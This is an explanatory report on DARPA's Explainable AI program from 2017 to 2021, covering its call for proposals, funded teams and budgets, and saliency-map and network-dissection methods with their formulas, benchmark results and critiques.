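# What DARPA's Explainable AI program produced between 2017 and 2021, and what became of it

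## What DARPA asked for and whom it funded, 2015–2017

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a program of that name from May 2017 to 2021. It paid eleven teams from universities and companies to build AI systems that explain themselves to users, and a twelfth team to study the psychology of explanation. Planning began in 2015, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective whose lead author, David Gunning, was the program's first manager.

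### Why neural networks are hard to explain

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. In a network that classifies photographs, the first layer receives the pixels and the last one gives a score for each possible label, say 0.93 for "cat". A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by going through many labeled examples and repeatedly adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the network's errors. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a set of slides from the program's first year, gives the usual picture of a trained network, in which units in the first layer respond to simple shapes, units in later layers to more complex structures, and units in the deepest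 layers to abstract concepts.

Reading the weights of such a network doesn't explain its answer, even though anyone who has the file can read all several million of them. No single weight stands for whiskers, and the score for "cat" depends on a great many weights at once.

Older AI programs had less of this problem. They applied logical rules to symbols that people could more or less read, so they could print a trace of their steps. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that opened the program, notes that researchers built explanations from those traces. These explanations still fell short of what users needed, because a summary of a program's inner workings is often not a sufficient explanation, as Gunning and Aha (2019) point out in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. The rule-based programs also proved too brittle for the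 real world. Machine learning replaced them because it worked better, but it did not provide a readable trace.

Many explanations of neural networks are post hoc, meaning that they are computed after the network has been trained without explanation in mind. The alternative is to train a model whose structure a person can read. A black-box method changes a model's input and records what happens to the output, without using the units in between.

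An explanation produced by any method is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually caused the output. "This is a cat because it has whiskers" may fully satisfy a user and still be unfaithful, if the network relied on the sofa in the background. A user's approval therefore does not show that an explanation is faithful. Faithfulness is difficult to check because nobody knows beforehand what the network relied on.

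### What already existed in 2016

This line of research began before DARPA's call, which cites a fair amount of earlier work. In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published a way to visualize the layers of an image network using what they called a deconvolutional network. Their method picks one unit that an image has activated, sets the other units in the same layer to zero, and runs the network's operations backwards to the pixels. This produces a picture of the pattern that activated the unit.

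In 2015, Benjamin Letham, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues used Bayesian rule lists to learn a readable model from data instead of explaining an opaque one. The model is a short series of if–then rules, each with a probability, that a doctor can follow from top to bottom. They applied the method to predicting strokes.

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, is a black-box method. It makes many altered copies of one input, such as a photograph with different patches blanked out, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model for inputs close to the original. The patches with the largest weights serve as the explanation.

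In 2016, Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues trained a network to generate written explanations of image classifications. Todd Kulesza and colleagues had built and tested an explanation interface in 2015, but for a very simple text classifier. DARPA wanted teams to extend this work to more complex learning systems.

### The call for proposals

DARPA published the call on August 10, 2016, with a deadline of November 1. It wanted explanations for end users, the people who rely on an AI system's output, rather than for the engineers who build it. One of DARPA's examples was an intelligence analyst who gets recommendations from an algorithm that sifts large amounts of data, and needs to know why it flagged a certain activity. Another was a test operator who needs to know why a new autonomous system acts as it does, in order to decide how to use it on later missions. This choice of audience matters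 for judging the results, because a picture of what activates a unit in a network's fourth layer may help an engineer but does little for an analyst reviewing alerts.

A good explanation was supposed to help the user understand why the system had done one thing and not another, when it would succeed or fail, and when to trust it. It might also let users correct the system's mistakes, although DARPA conceded that this was beyond most machine-learning techniques of the time. Each team had to build both a model that lent itself to explanation and an interface to present the explanation. Gunning (2016) therefore specified in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the slides for a briefing to prospective bidders, that every team should combine a machine-learning group with a human-computer interaction group.

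For the model, DARPA sketched three strategies and left bidders free to mix them or propose something else.

- Deep explanation keeps the deep neural network (one with many layers) but changes its design or training so that it learns features people can recognize. It also covers training a second network to produce explanations, much as captioning systems produce descriptions of images.
- Interpretable models replace the opaque network with something more structured. Besides rule lists, the call mentions models of cause and effect, and grammars that describe a scene or an activity as a combination of parts. DARPA assumed that such models would usually be less accurate.
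- Model induction treats any existing model as a black box, experiments on it and infers a simpler model that approximates its behavior. LIME is the call's example.

Two of these suggestions do not require explanations to be faithful. In the call, DARPA says that the second network, which generates the explanations, need not identify the features the original network used. Under model induction, it invites techniques that would "rationalize" plausible explanations, such as by generating stories. Either approach could produce a fluent, plausible explanation that is wrong about the cause. The measures of success in Gunning's briefing were user satisfaction, the user's mental model of how the system behaves, task performance, trust and the ability to correct errors. None of them tests faithfulness directly. The mental model comes closest, since a user who can predict what the system will do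 next has probably learned something true about it.

DARPA also set two areas in which teams had to show results, data analytics and autonomy. Data analytics meant classifying events of interest in mixed material such as video, images and text. This area was modeled on the daily work of analysts, who have to weed out false alarms from algorithms whose accuracy can drift as the data change. Autonomy meant explaining agents that learn to act in simulated missions by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. DARPA wanted explanations of the higher-level decisions that matter to a person planning a mission, and had little interest in how an agent controls its motors. The suggested test beds included ArduPilot, an open-source drone autopilot that can run in simulation.

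The program was scheduled to run for four years from May 2017. In the first phase, lasting 18 months, each team would demonstrate its technology on problems of its own choosing. In the second, lasting 30 months, the teams would be compared on common problems set by a government evaluator, a role that went to the US Naval Research Laboratory. Three rounds of evaluation were planned, one in the first phase and two in the second. The teams would then hand over their software as a toolkit that, according to DARPA's web page *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, "could be used to develop future explainable AI systems".

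The psychology team had a separate timetable. It was to summarize existing theories of explanation by the end of the first year and turn them into a computational model by the end of the second. The model was to predict how well a given explanation would work.

### The twelve teams

The table below draws on Gunning and Aha and on Gunning's 2017 slides to show who took part and what each team planned to build. Plans changed later, so the table shows intentions more than results.

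| Lead | Partners | Explainable model | Explanation interface | Problem area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Boston University, University of Amsterdam, Kitware | Deep networks, explained by additional networks or built from explicit modules | "Reflexive" explanations straight from the model; "rational" ones that consider the user's beliefs | Both |
| Charles River Analytics | University of Massachusetts, Brown University, Roth Cognitive Engineering | Causal model inferred from experiments on a trained network | Narratives of what influenced the output | Both |
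| University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | Oregon State University, Michigan State University | Graphs that break scenes and tasks into parts, combined with deep networks | Dialogue about composition, causes and utility | Both |
| Oregon State University | None listed | Programs whose choice points are trained neural networks | Visual and verbal tools for test pilots deciding whether to accept an agent | Autonomy |
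| Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) | Carnegie Mellon, Army Cyber Institute at West Point, University of Edinburgh, University of Michigan | Neural networks linked to a model of human cognition | Interactive displays for reviewing and training a simulated drone | Autonomy |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Stanford University | Reinforcement learning designed for explanation, plus methods for existing black-box agents | Interactive explanations of changing systems | Autonomy |
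| SRI International | University of Toronto, University of Guelph, University of California, San Diego | Deep networks with attention mechanisms, which weight parts of the input, and image-generating networks | "Show-and-tell": a justification in words with visual evidence | Data analytics |
| Raytheon BBN Technologies | Georgia Tech, MIT, University of Texas at Austin | Deep networks with concept labels on individual units | Statements, visualizations, similar cases and reasons against other answers | Data analytics |
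| University of Texas at Dallas | UCLA, Texas A&M, Indian Institute of Technology Delhi | Probabilistic logic models that allow efficient calculation | Diagrams that users can explore and correct | Data analytics |
| Texas A&M University | Washington State University | Simple models that learn to mimic deep ones | Interactive heat maps and clusters of topics | Data analytics |
| Rutgers University | None listed | Selection of the training examples that best convey a model's inference | The chosen examples | Data analytics |
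| Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) | MacroCognition, Michigan Technological University | Psychological model of explanation | None; advice to the other teams and the evaluator | Not applicable |

The teams did not divide neatly among the three strategies. Gunning lists six of the eleven under deep explanation, including Charles River, but the slide on Charles River's project puts it under model induction. The slide also uses the term "grey box", because the team planned to probe the network's internal representations as well as its outputs. The teams also overlapped, since Carnegie Mellon, UCLA, Oregon State and Texas A&M each led one team and supplied partners to another.

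Several of the researchers were continuing work that DARPA had cited in the call. Trevor Darrell, who led the Berkeley team, and Zeynep Akata, one of its members, co-wrote Hendricks and colleagues' 2016 paper on generating explanations in words. Margaret Burnett and Weng-Keen Wong of the Oregon State team had worked with Kulesza on the 2015 interface study. The call also cited work on causal models by David Jensen, who joined the Charles River team, and on scene grammars by Song-Chun Zhu, who led the UCLA team. The program therefore funded four more years of several research agendas that were already under way, which makes it harder to say what its money added.

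Gunning told bidders to expect 8 to 12 development teams, each receiving roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. The known awards fit that range. Charles River Analytics put the four-year contract for its team, which included three partners, at close to $8 million. Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* gives $7.1 million over four years for a group of eight computer scientists, while a trade-press announcement, *OSU Gets $6.5M DARPA Grant for AI Research* (2017), had reported the lower figure. For the psychology team, Michigan Tech's *Shane Mueller Awarded DARPA Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Grant* (2017) records $808,450 over four years for that university's part alone.

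One DARPA budget document lists $11.1 million for the program in fiscal year 2017, which ended that September. The following year's document lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request of $26.1 million for 2020. If Congress granted that request in full, the total before the program's last fiscal year comes to about $73 million.

### What counts as output and what counts as influence

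This report counts a paper as program output only if its acknowledgements or DARPA's own accounts identify it as such. Membership of a funded team is not enough, because much of the field predates the program and many of the program's researchers had other projects and funders. Even an acknowledgement proves only that DARPA helped pay for the work, not that the work would not have happened otherwise. The report counts later work as influenced by the program only if there is a visible link: a citation that the later work relies on, reused code, a shared author or a stated debt. For example, DARPA's 2018 budget document describes Assured Autonomy, a program on safety guarantees for systems that learn, as an outgrowth of XAI. Resemblance alone is not evidence of influence, because two groups that had both read Zeiler and Fergus, or the LIME paper, could easily arrive at similar methods independently.

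## Heat maps of which pixels matter to a classifier, 2017–2021

At least three of the program's teams studied which parts of a photograph led a classifier to its label. The usual tool is a saliency map, a heat map that scores how much each part of the image mattered to the output. If the map for "cat" is hottest on the sofa, it suggests that the classifier relied heavily on the sofa, which a developer couldn't tell from the label alone.

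By 2017 there were two common ways to compute such a map. One uses gradients, which measure how much the score for a class would change if a pixel or unit changed very slightly. Grad-CAM, a popular gradient method that predates the program, weights each channel in a late layer of the network by the average gradient of the class score, then adds the channels up. The resulting map is coarse, only 7 by 7 squares for ResNet50, a common network. The other way is to cover parts of the photograph and record how the score changes, as LIME does with its blanked-out patches.

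### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, covered parts of the image at random. All three worked at Boston University, a partner in the Berkeley team, and their paper acknowledges support from the XAI program. RISE is a black-box method, so it needs only the photograph and the classifier's scores. It works as follows:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 (keep) or 0 (hide) with equal probability.
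2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the photograph, 224 by 224 pixels, with smooth transitions between the cells. Then shift it by a random number of pixels and crop it to fit.
3. Multiply the photograph by this mask, which darkens the hidden areas, and record the classifier's score for the class in question.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and average the masks, giving each one a weight equal to its score.

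The small grid reduces the number of ways to hide parts of the picture, which for individual pixels is far too large for a sample to cover. It also avoids tiny changes scattered across pixels, which can swing a classifier's score for reasons that have little to do with the picture's content.

The formula for the importance of a pixel λ is

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{s_1M_1(\lambda)+s_2M_2(\lambda)+\dots+s_NM_N(\lambda)}{N\,\bar m}$$

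where N is the number of masks, M₁(λ) is the first mask's value at that pixel, s₁ is the classifier's score for the class when that mask covers the photograph, and so on for the other masks. The average mask value, m̄, is 0.5 here. In words, the importance of a pixel is roughly the average score over all the masks that left it visible.

A made-up photograph divided into 2 by 2 cells illustrates the arithmetic. A cat's face is in the top left cell, its body is in the top right, and the bottom two cells show a sofa. To keep the example short, the six masks that leave exactly two cells visible replace the random masks.

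| Visible cells | Score for "cat" |
|---|---|
| Face, body | 0.9 |
| Face, left sofa | 0.6 |
| Face, right sofa | 0.6 |
| Body, left sofa | 0.2 |
| Body, right sofa | 0.2 |
| Left sofa, right sofa | 0.1 |

N · m̄ is 6 × 0.5 = 3, so the face gets (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.70 and the body gets (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.43. Each sofa cell gets (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.30, mostly because it was once visible together with the face. A RISE score is therefore meaningful only relative to the other scores in the same map.

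Real masks are random, so by chance some background pixels share more masks with the important region than others do, which makes the map noisy. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50, and still found some maps noisy, especially for images with objects of varying sizes. They also acknowledge that running the classifier so many times takes a lot of computation.

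One of their examples is a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50 also found a cow. The map for "cow" was hottest on the one black sheep. They guess that the training photographs contained few black sheep.

### The deletion and insertion tests

A common check on saliency maps at the time was the pointing game. It counts how often the hottest pixel falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object, so it measures agreement with people. A classifier might recognize a car partly by the road underneath it, and a map that correctly highlighted the road would lose points. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore proposed two tests that involve only the classifier.

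The deletion test blacks out the photograph's pixels a few at a time, starting with those ranked highest on the map, and runs the classifier after each step. It then plots the probability of the original label against the share of pixels removed. If the highest-ranked pixels do matter to the classifier, the probability drops sharply early on and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the sharp pixels in the same order, so a large area indicates a good map.

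The insertion test adds pixels to a blurred canvas, which has no sharp edges. On a blank canvas, if the first pixels to appear happen to form an oval, the classifier may confidently report a balloon. Blur reduces this problem. The deletion test replaces pixels with black instead, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

These are the results on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. "Sliding window" is an older method that covers up one square of the image at a time.

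| Method | Deletion, ResNet50 (lower is better) | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 (higher is better) | Insertion, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.0980 | 0.7267 | 0.6663 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.1014 | 0.6940 | 0.6167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.1087 | 0.6766 | 0.6149 |
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.1158 | 0.6618 | 0.5917 |

RISE came first in every column, even against Grad-CAM, which has access to the network's internals. But the comparison with LIME was slightly uneven, because LIME ran with 1,000 samples per image, the setting in its published code, while RISE had four or eight times as many. On VGG16, RISE's lead over LIME in the deletion test was 0.0034, not much more than the standard deviation of 0.0025 across three runs of RISE. RISE may also have had an advantage in that test because it blacks out pixels, which is close to what RISE does to build its maps.

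RISE had mixed results on the pointing game. On the PASCAL VOC dataset, it scored 87.3% with VGG16, while the best rival scored 80.0%. With ResNet50, it scored 88.9%, less than the 90.6% for CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM.

### D-RISE: explaining object detectors

An object detector draws boxes around the things in a photograph and labels each box. RISE can't explain a detector's output directly because there is no single score by which to weight the masks. A detector produces many candidate boxes before keeping a few, and hiding part of the image changes all of them.

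Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, solved this with a similarity score. Their method, D-RISE, runs the detector on each masked image, finds the candidate most similar to the detection under study, and uses that similarity as the weight of the mask. The rest is the same as in RISE. The similarity between the target detection t and a candidate j is

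$$s(t,j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t,L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\lVert P_t\rVert\,\lVert P_j\rVert}\cdot O_j$$

IoU, or intersection over union, is the area that the two boxes L share, divided by the total area they cover. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists of class probabilities P, which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. O_j is the detector's estimate of the probability that the candidate box contains any object. D-RISE drops this factor for detectors that don't provide that estimate.

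Because the three factors are multiplied, a candidate has to match in every respect to score high. A candidate with an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an object probability of 0.5 scores 0.36. A candidate in exactly the right place but with a completely different class scores close to zero.

The target can be any box, including one the detector failed to report. In one photograph the detector missed a backpack, but the D-RISE map for the missing box highlighted the straps. That suggests the network had picked up the relevant features and lost the backpack at a later stage.

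On the YOLOv3 detector, D-RISE scored 0.562 for insertion, against 0.456 for plain gradients and 0.405 for Grad-CAM. Its deletion score, where lower is better, was only slightly better than that of plain gradients, at 0.0440 against 0.0464. The other two methods were fairly weak baselines because they weren't designed for detectors and explained only the class score.

Petsiuk and colleagues got stronger evidence by planting a flaw in a detector, YOLOv3. In its training photographs, they put a colored dot at one corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign. On normal photographs, the detector's precision for these two categories was 11% to 13% lower in relative terms, with no drop for other categories. When the researchers moved the dot around, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant where there was only background, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. The researchers knew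 what the network had relied on, which is unusual, but they showed only a few examples and did not measure how often the map was right.

D-RISE is slow. With 5,000 masks, it took about 70 seconds per image for YOLOv3 and 170 for the detector Faster R-CNN on a data-center graphics card. The program deserves only part of the credit for D-RISE, since Petsiuk did the work as an intern at Adobe, where four of the co-authors worked, and the paper acknowledges partial support from DARPA.

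### Optimized masks: I-GOS and iGOS++

Instead of averaging thousands of random masks, one can search for a single good one. Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi had set this up as an optimization problem in 2017, and the Oregon State team started from their version. The goal is to find the mask M that minimizes

$$f_c\big(I\odot M+\tilde I\odot(1-M)\big)+\lambda_1\lVert 1-M\rVert_1+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(M)$$

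Ĩ is a heavily blurred copy of the photograph I, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mixed image shows the original photograph where the mask M is 1 and the blurred copy where M is 0. The first term is the classifier's score for class c on this mixed image. The second term penalizes blurring a large area, and the third, called total variation, penalizes ragged edges in the mask. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. The solution is a small, smooth region whose removal sharply lowers the score.

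The usual method is to adjust the mask repeatedly in the direction of the gradient, but the search often gets stuck at a mask that no small adjustment improves, even though much better ones exist. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2019) introduced a method called I-GOS, which uses the fact that a completely blurred image has a score near zero. At each step, I-GOS averages the gradients at about 20 points between the current mask and full blur, using an existing technique called integrated gradients. The average points more reliably towards masks that lower the score, and the penalties keep the blurred area small.

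I-GOS took about 6 seconds per image, compared with 62 for RISE on the same graphics card and less than 1 for Grad-CAM. On ResNet50 at full resolution, I-GOS scored 0.042 on the deletion test and RISE scored 0.120 (lower is better). This lead was expected because I-GOS minimizes almost exactly what the deletion test measures. Its lead on the insertion test was much smaller, 0.585 to 0.564 (higher is better).

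The RISE paper had reported an insertion score of 0.727 for the same network. Qi and colleagues blurred the starting image more heavily because they found that the classifier could sometimes still recognize the object through the original blur. Insertion scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the blur is the same.

The team also had to guard against masks that fool the classifier without explaining anything. For example, a mask can destroy the classifier's confidence by breaking up a spider's legs at a few points, without covering the legs. To prevent this, the method adds random noise to the image during the search. Removing the penalty on ragged masks slightly improved the deletion score on VGG19, from 0.034 to 0.031, but lowered the insertion score from 0.525 to 0.371. A worse explanation can therefore get a better deletion score, so the two scores need to be read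 together. Qi and colleagues also report that I-GOS usually fails when the classifier's confidence is very low or its prediction is wrong, which are cases where a user would particularly want an explanation.

*iGOS++* (2020) extends the search to satisfy both tests at once, finding a region that lowers the classifier's score when blurred and keeps it high when shown alone. According to the Oregon State team's review of its work in the program, *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), this raised the insertion score at high resolution from 59% to 72%.

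The review also describes the method's most practical result, which came from a network the team had trained on more than 10,000 chest X-rays to recognize COVID-19. iGOS++ showed that the network sometimes relied on characters printed in the corner of the image, and that it classified some patients as having COVID-19 based on the printed character alone. Grad-CAM's coarse map had highlighted only the chest area in general. After the researchers removed the characters from the data, the classifiers performed significantly better on new images.

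The same review casts doubt on whether one heat map can explain a decision. The team searched 5,000 ImageNet photographs for small regions that alone preserved at least 90% of the network's confidence. In about 80% of the photographs, a region covering no more than a fifth of the image was enough. But about 30% of the photographs had more than one such region, with little overlap, and a single heat map may show only one. When the team asked people to predict the network's behavior on partly covered images, neither Grad-CAM nor I-GOS maps helped significantly. This was a serious shortcoming, because DARPA had wanted explanations that improve users' mental models.

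### Guided Zoom

In *Guided Zoom* (2018), Bargal, Zunino and colleagues used saliency maps to correct the classifier rather than to inform people. On a dataset of 120 dog breeds, their network's first choice was right 86.9% of the time, but the correct breed was among its top five choices 98.9% of the time. They reasoned that the evidence for each candidate might help pick the right one.

The method first computes a saliency map for each training photograph that the network classified correctly and cuts out a patch around the hottest point. It then blacks out that point and repeats the process, up to twice. For a bird, this might produce the head, then the tail, then a wing. A second network learns to classify these patches. For a new photograph, the method computes a map for each of the top three or five labels, cuts out the corresponding patches and has the second network score them. The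 final label depends on a weighted sum in which the original prediction counts for 0.4 and the patches for 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Dataset | ResNet-101 alone | With Guided Zoom (top five labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (200 species) | 82.3% | 85.4% |
| Dogs (120 breeds) | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Aircraft (100 variants) | 87.5% | 89.1% |

The method also raised the accuracy of a stronger network designed for such fine distinctions, from 86.5% to 87.7% on birds and from 89.9% to 90.7% on aircraft. Some of the gain may come simply from adding a second network that works on close-ups.

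In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides, Matt Turek presents this result as evidence that explanation techniques can improve accuracy, with slightly lower figures for dogs (88.3%) and aircraft (88.9%). He credits UC Berkeley, which led the team, although four of the seven authors were at Boston University and none was at Berkeley. He also says the approach confirms that the classifier is looking in the correct locations, which is too strong a claim. Guided Zoom checks whether the evidence resembles the evidence behind earlier correct answers, so if the network had learned to recognize aircraft by the runway, the check would accept a runway as evidence.

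### Infidelity and sensitivity

Carnegie Mellon researchers worked on measuring explanations. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat a saliency map as a set of predictions about the model. If a pixel has an importance of 0.6, then lowering its value by 1 should lower the output by 0.6. Infidelity is the average squared error of such predictions:

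$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi,f,x)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{T}\Phi(f,x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here x is the input, f is the model and Φ is the explanation, a list with one importance score per pixel. I, which earlier stood for the photograph, is now a list of random amounts to subtract from the pixels. Multiplying each amount by its pixel's score and adding the results gives the predicted drop in output, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop. For example, if two pixels have scores of 0.6 and 0.1, the predicted drop from subtracting 1 from both is 0.7. If the output actually drops by 0.5, the squared error is 0.04.

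The other measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by no more than a small distance r:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\mathrm{MAX}}(\Phi,f,x,r)=\max_{\lVert y-x\rVert\le r}\lVert\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\rVert$$

A low value means nearly identical photographs get nearly identical maps. A low value can't be the only goal, because a method that returned the same map for every photograph would score a perfect zero.

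Yeh and colleagues found that a moderate amount of smoothing made the maps both more stable and more faithful. On handwritten digits, averaging the gradient map over many noisy copies of the input cut sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84.

They also proved that several existing methods, including a widely used one based on Shapley values from game theory, are each optimal for a particular choice of the random change I. This connects methods from a scattered literature, but it also means that infidelity can't be used to choose the best method until someone decides which changes matter. Their own method for photographs minimizes infidelity when I is the removal of random squares. On ImageNet its infidelity was 0.04, against about 0.24 for integrated gradients, but it also had the highest sensitivity of the methods compared.

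The researchers trained one classifier to rely on a picture of a bird or frog and another to rely on the caption next to it. Sixteen participants looked at saliency maps and said which half of the image the model was using. They were right 88% of the time with the map that minimized infidelity and 47% to 53% of the time, about chance, with maps from three gradient methods. However, the researchers had computed the infidelity-minimizing map by removing exactly the left or right half of the image, so it was tailored to the question.

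The paper credits a DARPA contract and the company Accenture but does not name the XAI program, so it is probably program output. The I-GOS paper also gives only a contract number, but the Oregon State review describes the method as part of the team's work in the program, which makes its connection clearer.

### Maps that hardly depend on the network

The best-known objection of these years came from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers erases everything it has learned, so an explanation of its decisions should change completely. The researchers compared saliency maps before and after randomizing the weights, either layer by layer until every layer was random or one layer at a time with the others left intact. They also compared maps from a network trained on shuffled labels with maps from one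 trained on the correct labels.

Some popular methods did badly because their maps barely depended on the network's weights or training data. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, names guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradients on their way back to the image, and Guided Grad-CAM, which builds on it. Other researchers had proved that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, which explains why its maps show crisp outlines. A crisp outline of a cat looks like a good explanation for the label "cat" even if the network didn't use that outline.

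The problem affected the program's own work. The Oregon State team started with Excitation Backprop, a method that did well on the pointing game. The team concedes in its review that the method was not always reliable and tended to pick out strong edges whether or not the classification depended on them. Guided Zoom uses a variant that subtracts evidence that also supports other classes, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

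RISE and D-RISE are in a better position because they build their maps entirely from masks weighted by the model's measured outputs. When Petsiuk and colleagues randomized a detector's weights, the D-RISE maps became unintelligible, as they should. But passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

Other replies questioned the test itself. Yeh and colleagues randomized only the last layer of ResNet50 and found that the result depended on whether they distinguished pixels that raise the score from pixels that lower it. When they did, all the methods passed, with correlations of 0.10 to 0.18 between old and new maps. When they ignored the sign, the correlations rose to about 0.6 for the gradient methods and 0.28 for their own method. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*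 (2021) reports that every method tested that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to random weights.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images and the task. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight that object, because there is little else in the image. The researchers therefore built images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to classify only one of them. Guided backpropagation passed the check on these images. Its maps highlighted the relevant object and looked different from those of a random network. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but it doesn't show that its maps are faithful on ordinary photographs, where nobody knows the correct map.

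The test remained in use despite these doubts. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies it to detectors, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses it to check a newer type of image network.

### Masked images are unlike training images

RISE, D-RISE, I-GOS and the deletion and insertion tests all run the classifier on photographs with parts darkened or blurred, although it was trained on intact ones. A drop in the score may mean that the hidden region mattered, or only that the image now looks strange. Masking can also raise a score misleadingly, as with the oval that turns into a balloon. A test can't expose this error in a method that masks images the same way.

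The program's researchers knew about this and tried to keep masked images close to natural ones. RISE uses large, soft-edged masks. The Oregon State team replaced hidden regions with blur and added noise. In iGOS++, the team also penalized changes in the mask within areas of similar color, so that the mask's edges would tend to follow those of objects. The team's ablation results show that the noise and this smoothing penalty helped, but a half-blurred photograph is still unlike anything in the training data.

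Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed fixing the tests differently, by also removing the supposedly important pixels from the training images and retraining the network so that it has experience with such images. But the retrained network is no longer the one whose decisions needed explaining.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) put the objection in mathematical form in *Explaining by Removing*. They showed that 26 explanation methods, including RISE and LIME, differ only in how they remove parts of the input, which aspect of the model's behavior they study and how they summarize the results. RISE, for example, removes pixels by setting them to zero. Covert and colleagues argued that the only way of removing a part that is consistent with the standard rules of probability is to replace it with many different contents that are plausible given the rest of the input, and average the model's outputs.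 This can be feasible for a table of patient records, but photographs require another model to generate realistic content, and any errors in that model become errors in the explanation.

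## Naming what single units in a vision network detect, 2017–2020

A saliency map shows where in a photograph the evidence for a label is, but not what the network detected there. If the map highlights a ski slope, the network could have detected snow, the color white or the outline of a mountain. Researchers at MIT, a partner in the Raytheon BBN team, addressed this with network dissection, a method that names single units inside the network after what they detect, such as "snow" or "lamp".

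### Network dissection

In an image network, a unit usually means one channel of a convolutional layer. The channel applies the same small filter at every position in the image, producing a grid of activations that are high where the filter's pattern is present and low elsewhere. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 256 channels.

Researchers had previously named units by looking at the images that activated them most. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the job:

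1. Collect images with labels for what they contain. The researchers merged several existing datasets into one called Broden, which covers nearly 1,200 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colors. Most labels mark the exact pixels.
2. Run the network on every image and record the unit's activation at every position.
3. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
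4. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
5. For each concept, measure how far the marked pixels overlap with the pixels that carry its label.
6. Name the unit after the concept with the largest overlap, provided the overlap is greater than 0.04.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union, which D-RISE also uses to compare boxes:

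$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here M_k(x) is the set of pixels in image x that unit k marks, and L_c(x) is the set labeled c. The sums run over all images that have labels of the relevant kind.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 pixels, so the unit marks 5,000 of them. Lamps cover 8,000 pixels, and the unit marks 2,000 of those. The two sets together cover 5,000 + 8,000 − 2,000 = 11,000 pixels, so the overlap is 2,000 / 11,000 = 0.18. The unit also marks 1,000 of the 30,000 pixels that show beds, for an overlap of 1,000 / 34,000 = 0.03. The overlap is larger for lamps, so the unit is named "lamp".

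The strict threshold limits the scores of concepts that cover many pixels. If walls cover 100,000 pixels, a unit that responds only to walls can't score more than 5,000 / 100,000 = 0.05. A looser threshold can favor such concepts too much. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer journal version, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) describe one unit that responds to horses and another that responds to paintings. With a loose enough threshold, the best match for both is "brown". A unit's name therefore depends partly on the threshold the researchers chose.

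To check the names, the researchers showed people 15 images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and asked whether a given phrase described most of them. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, people could interpret 194 of the 256 units. For those units, they accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of names written by other people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns those units respond to.

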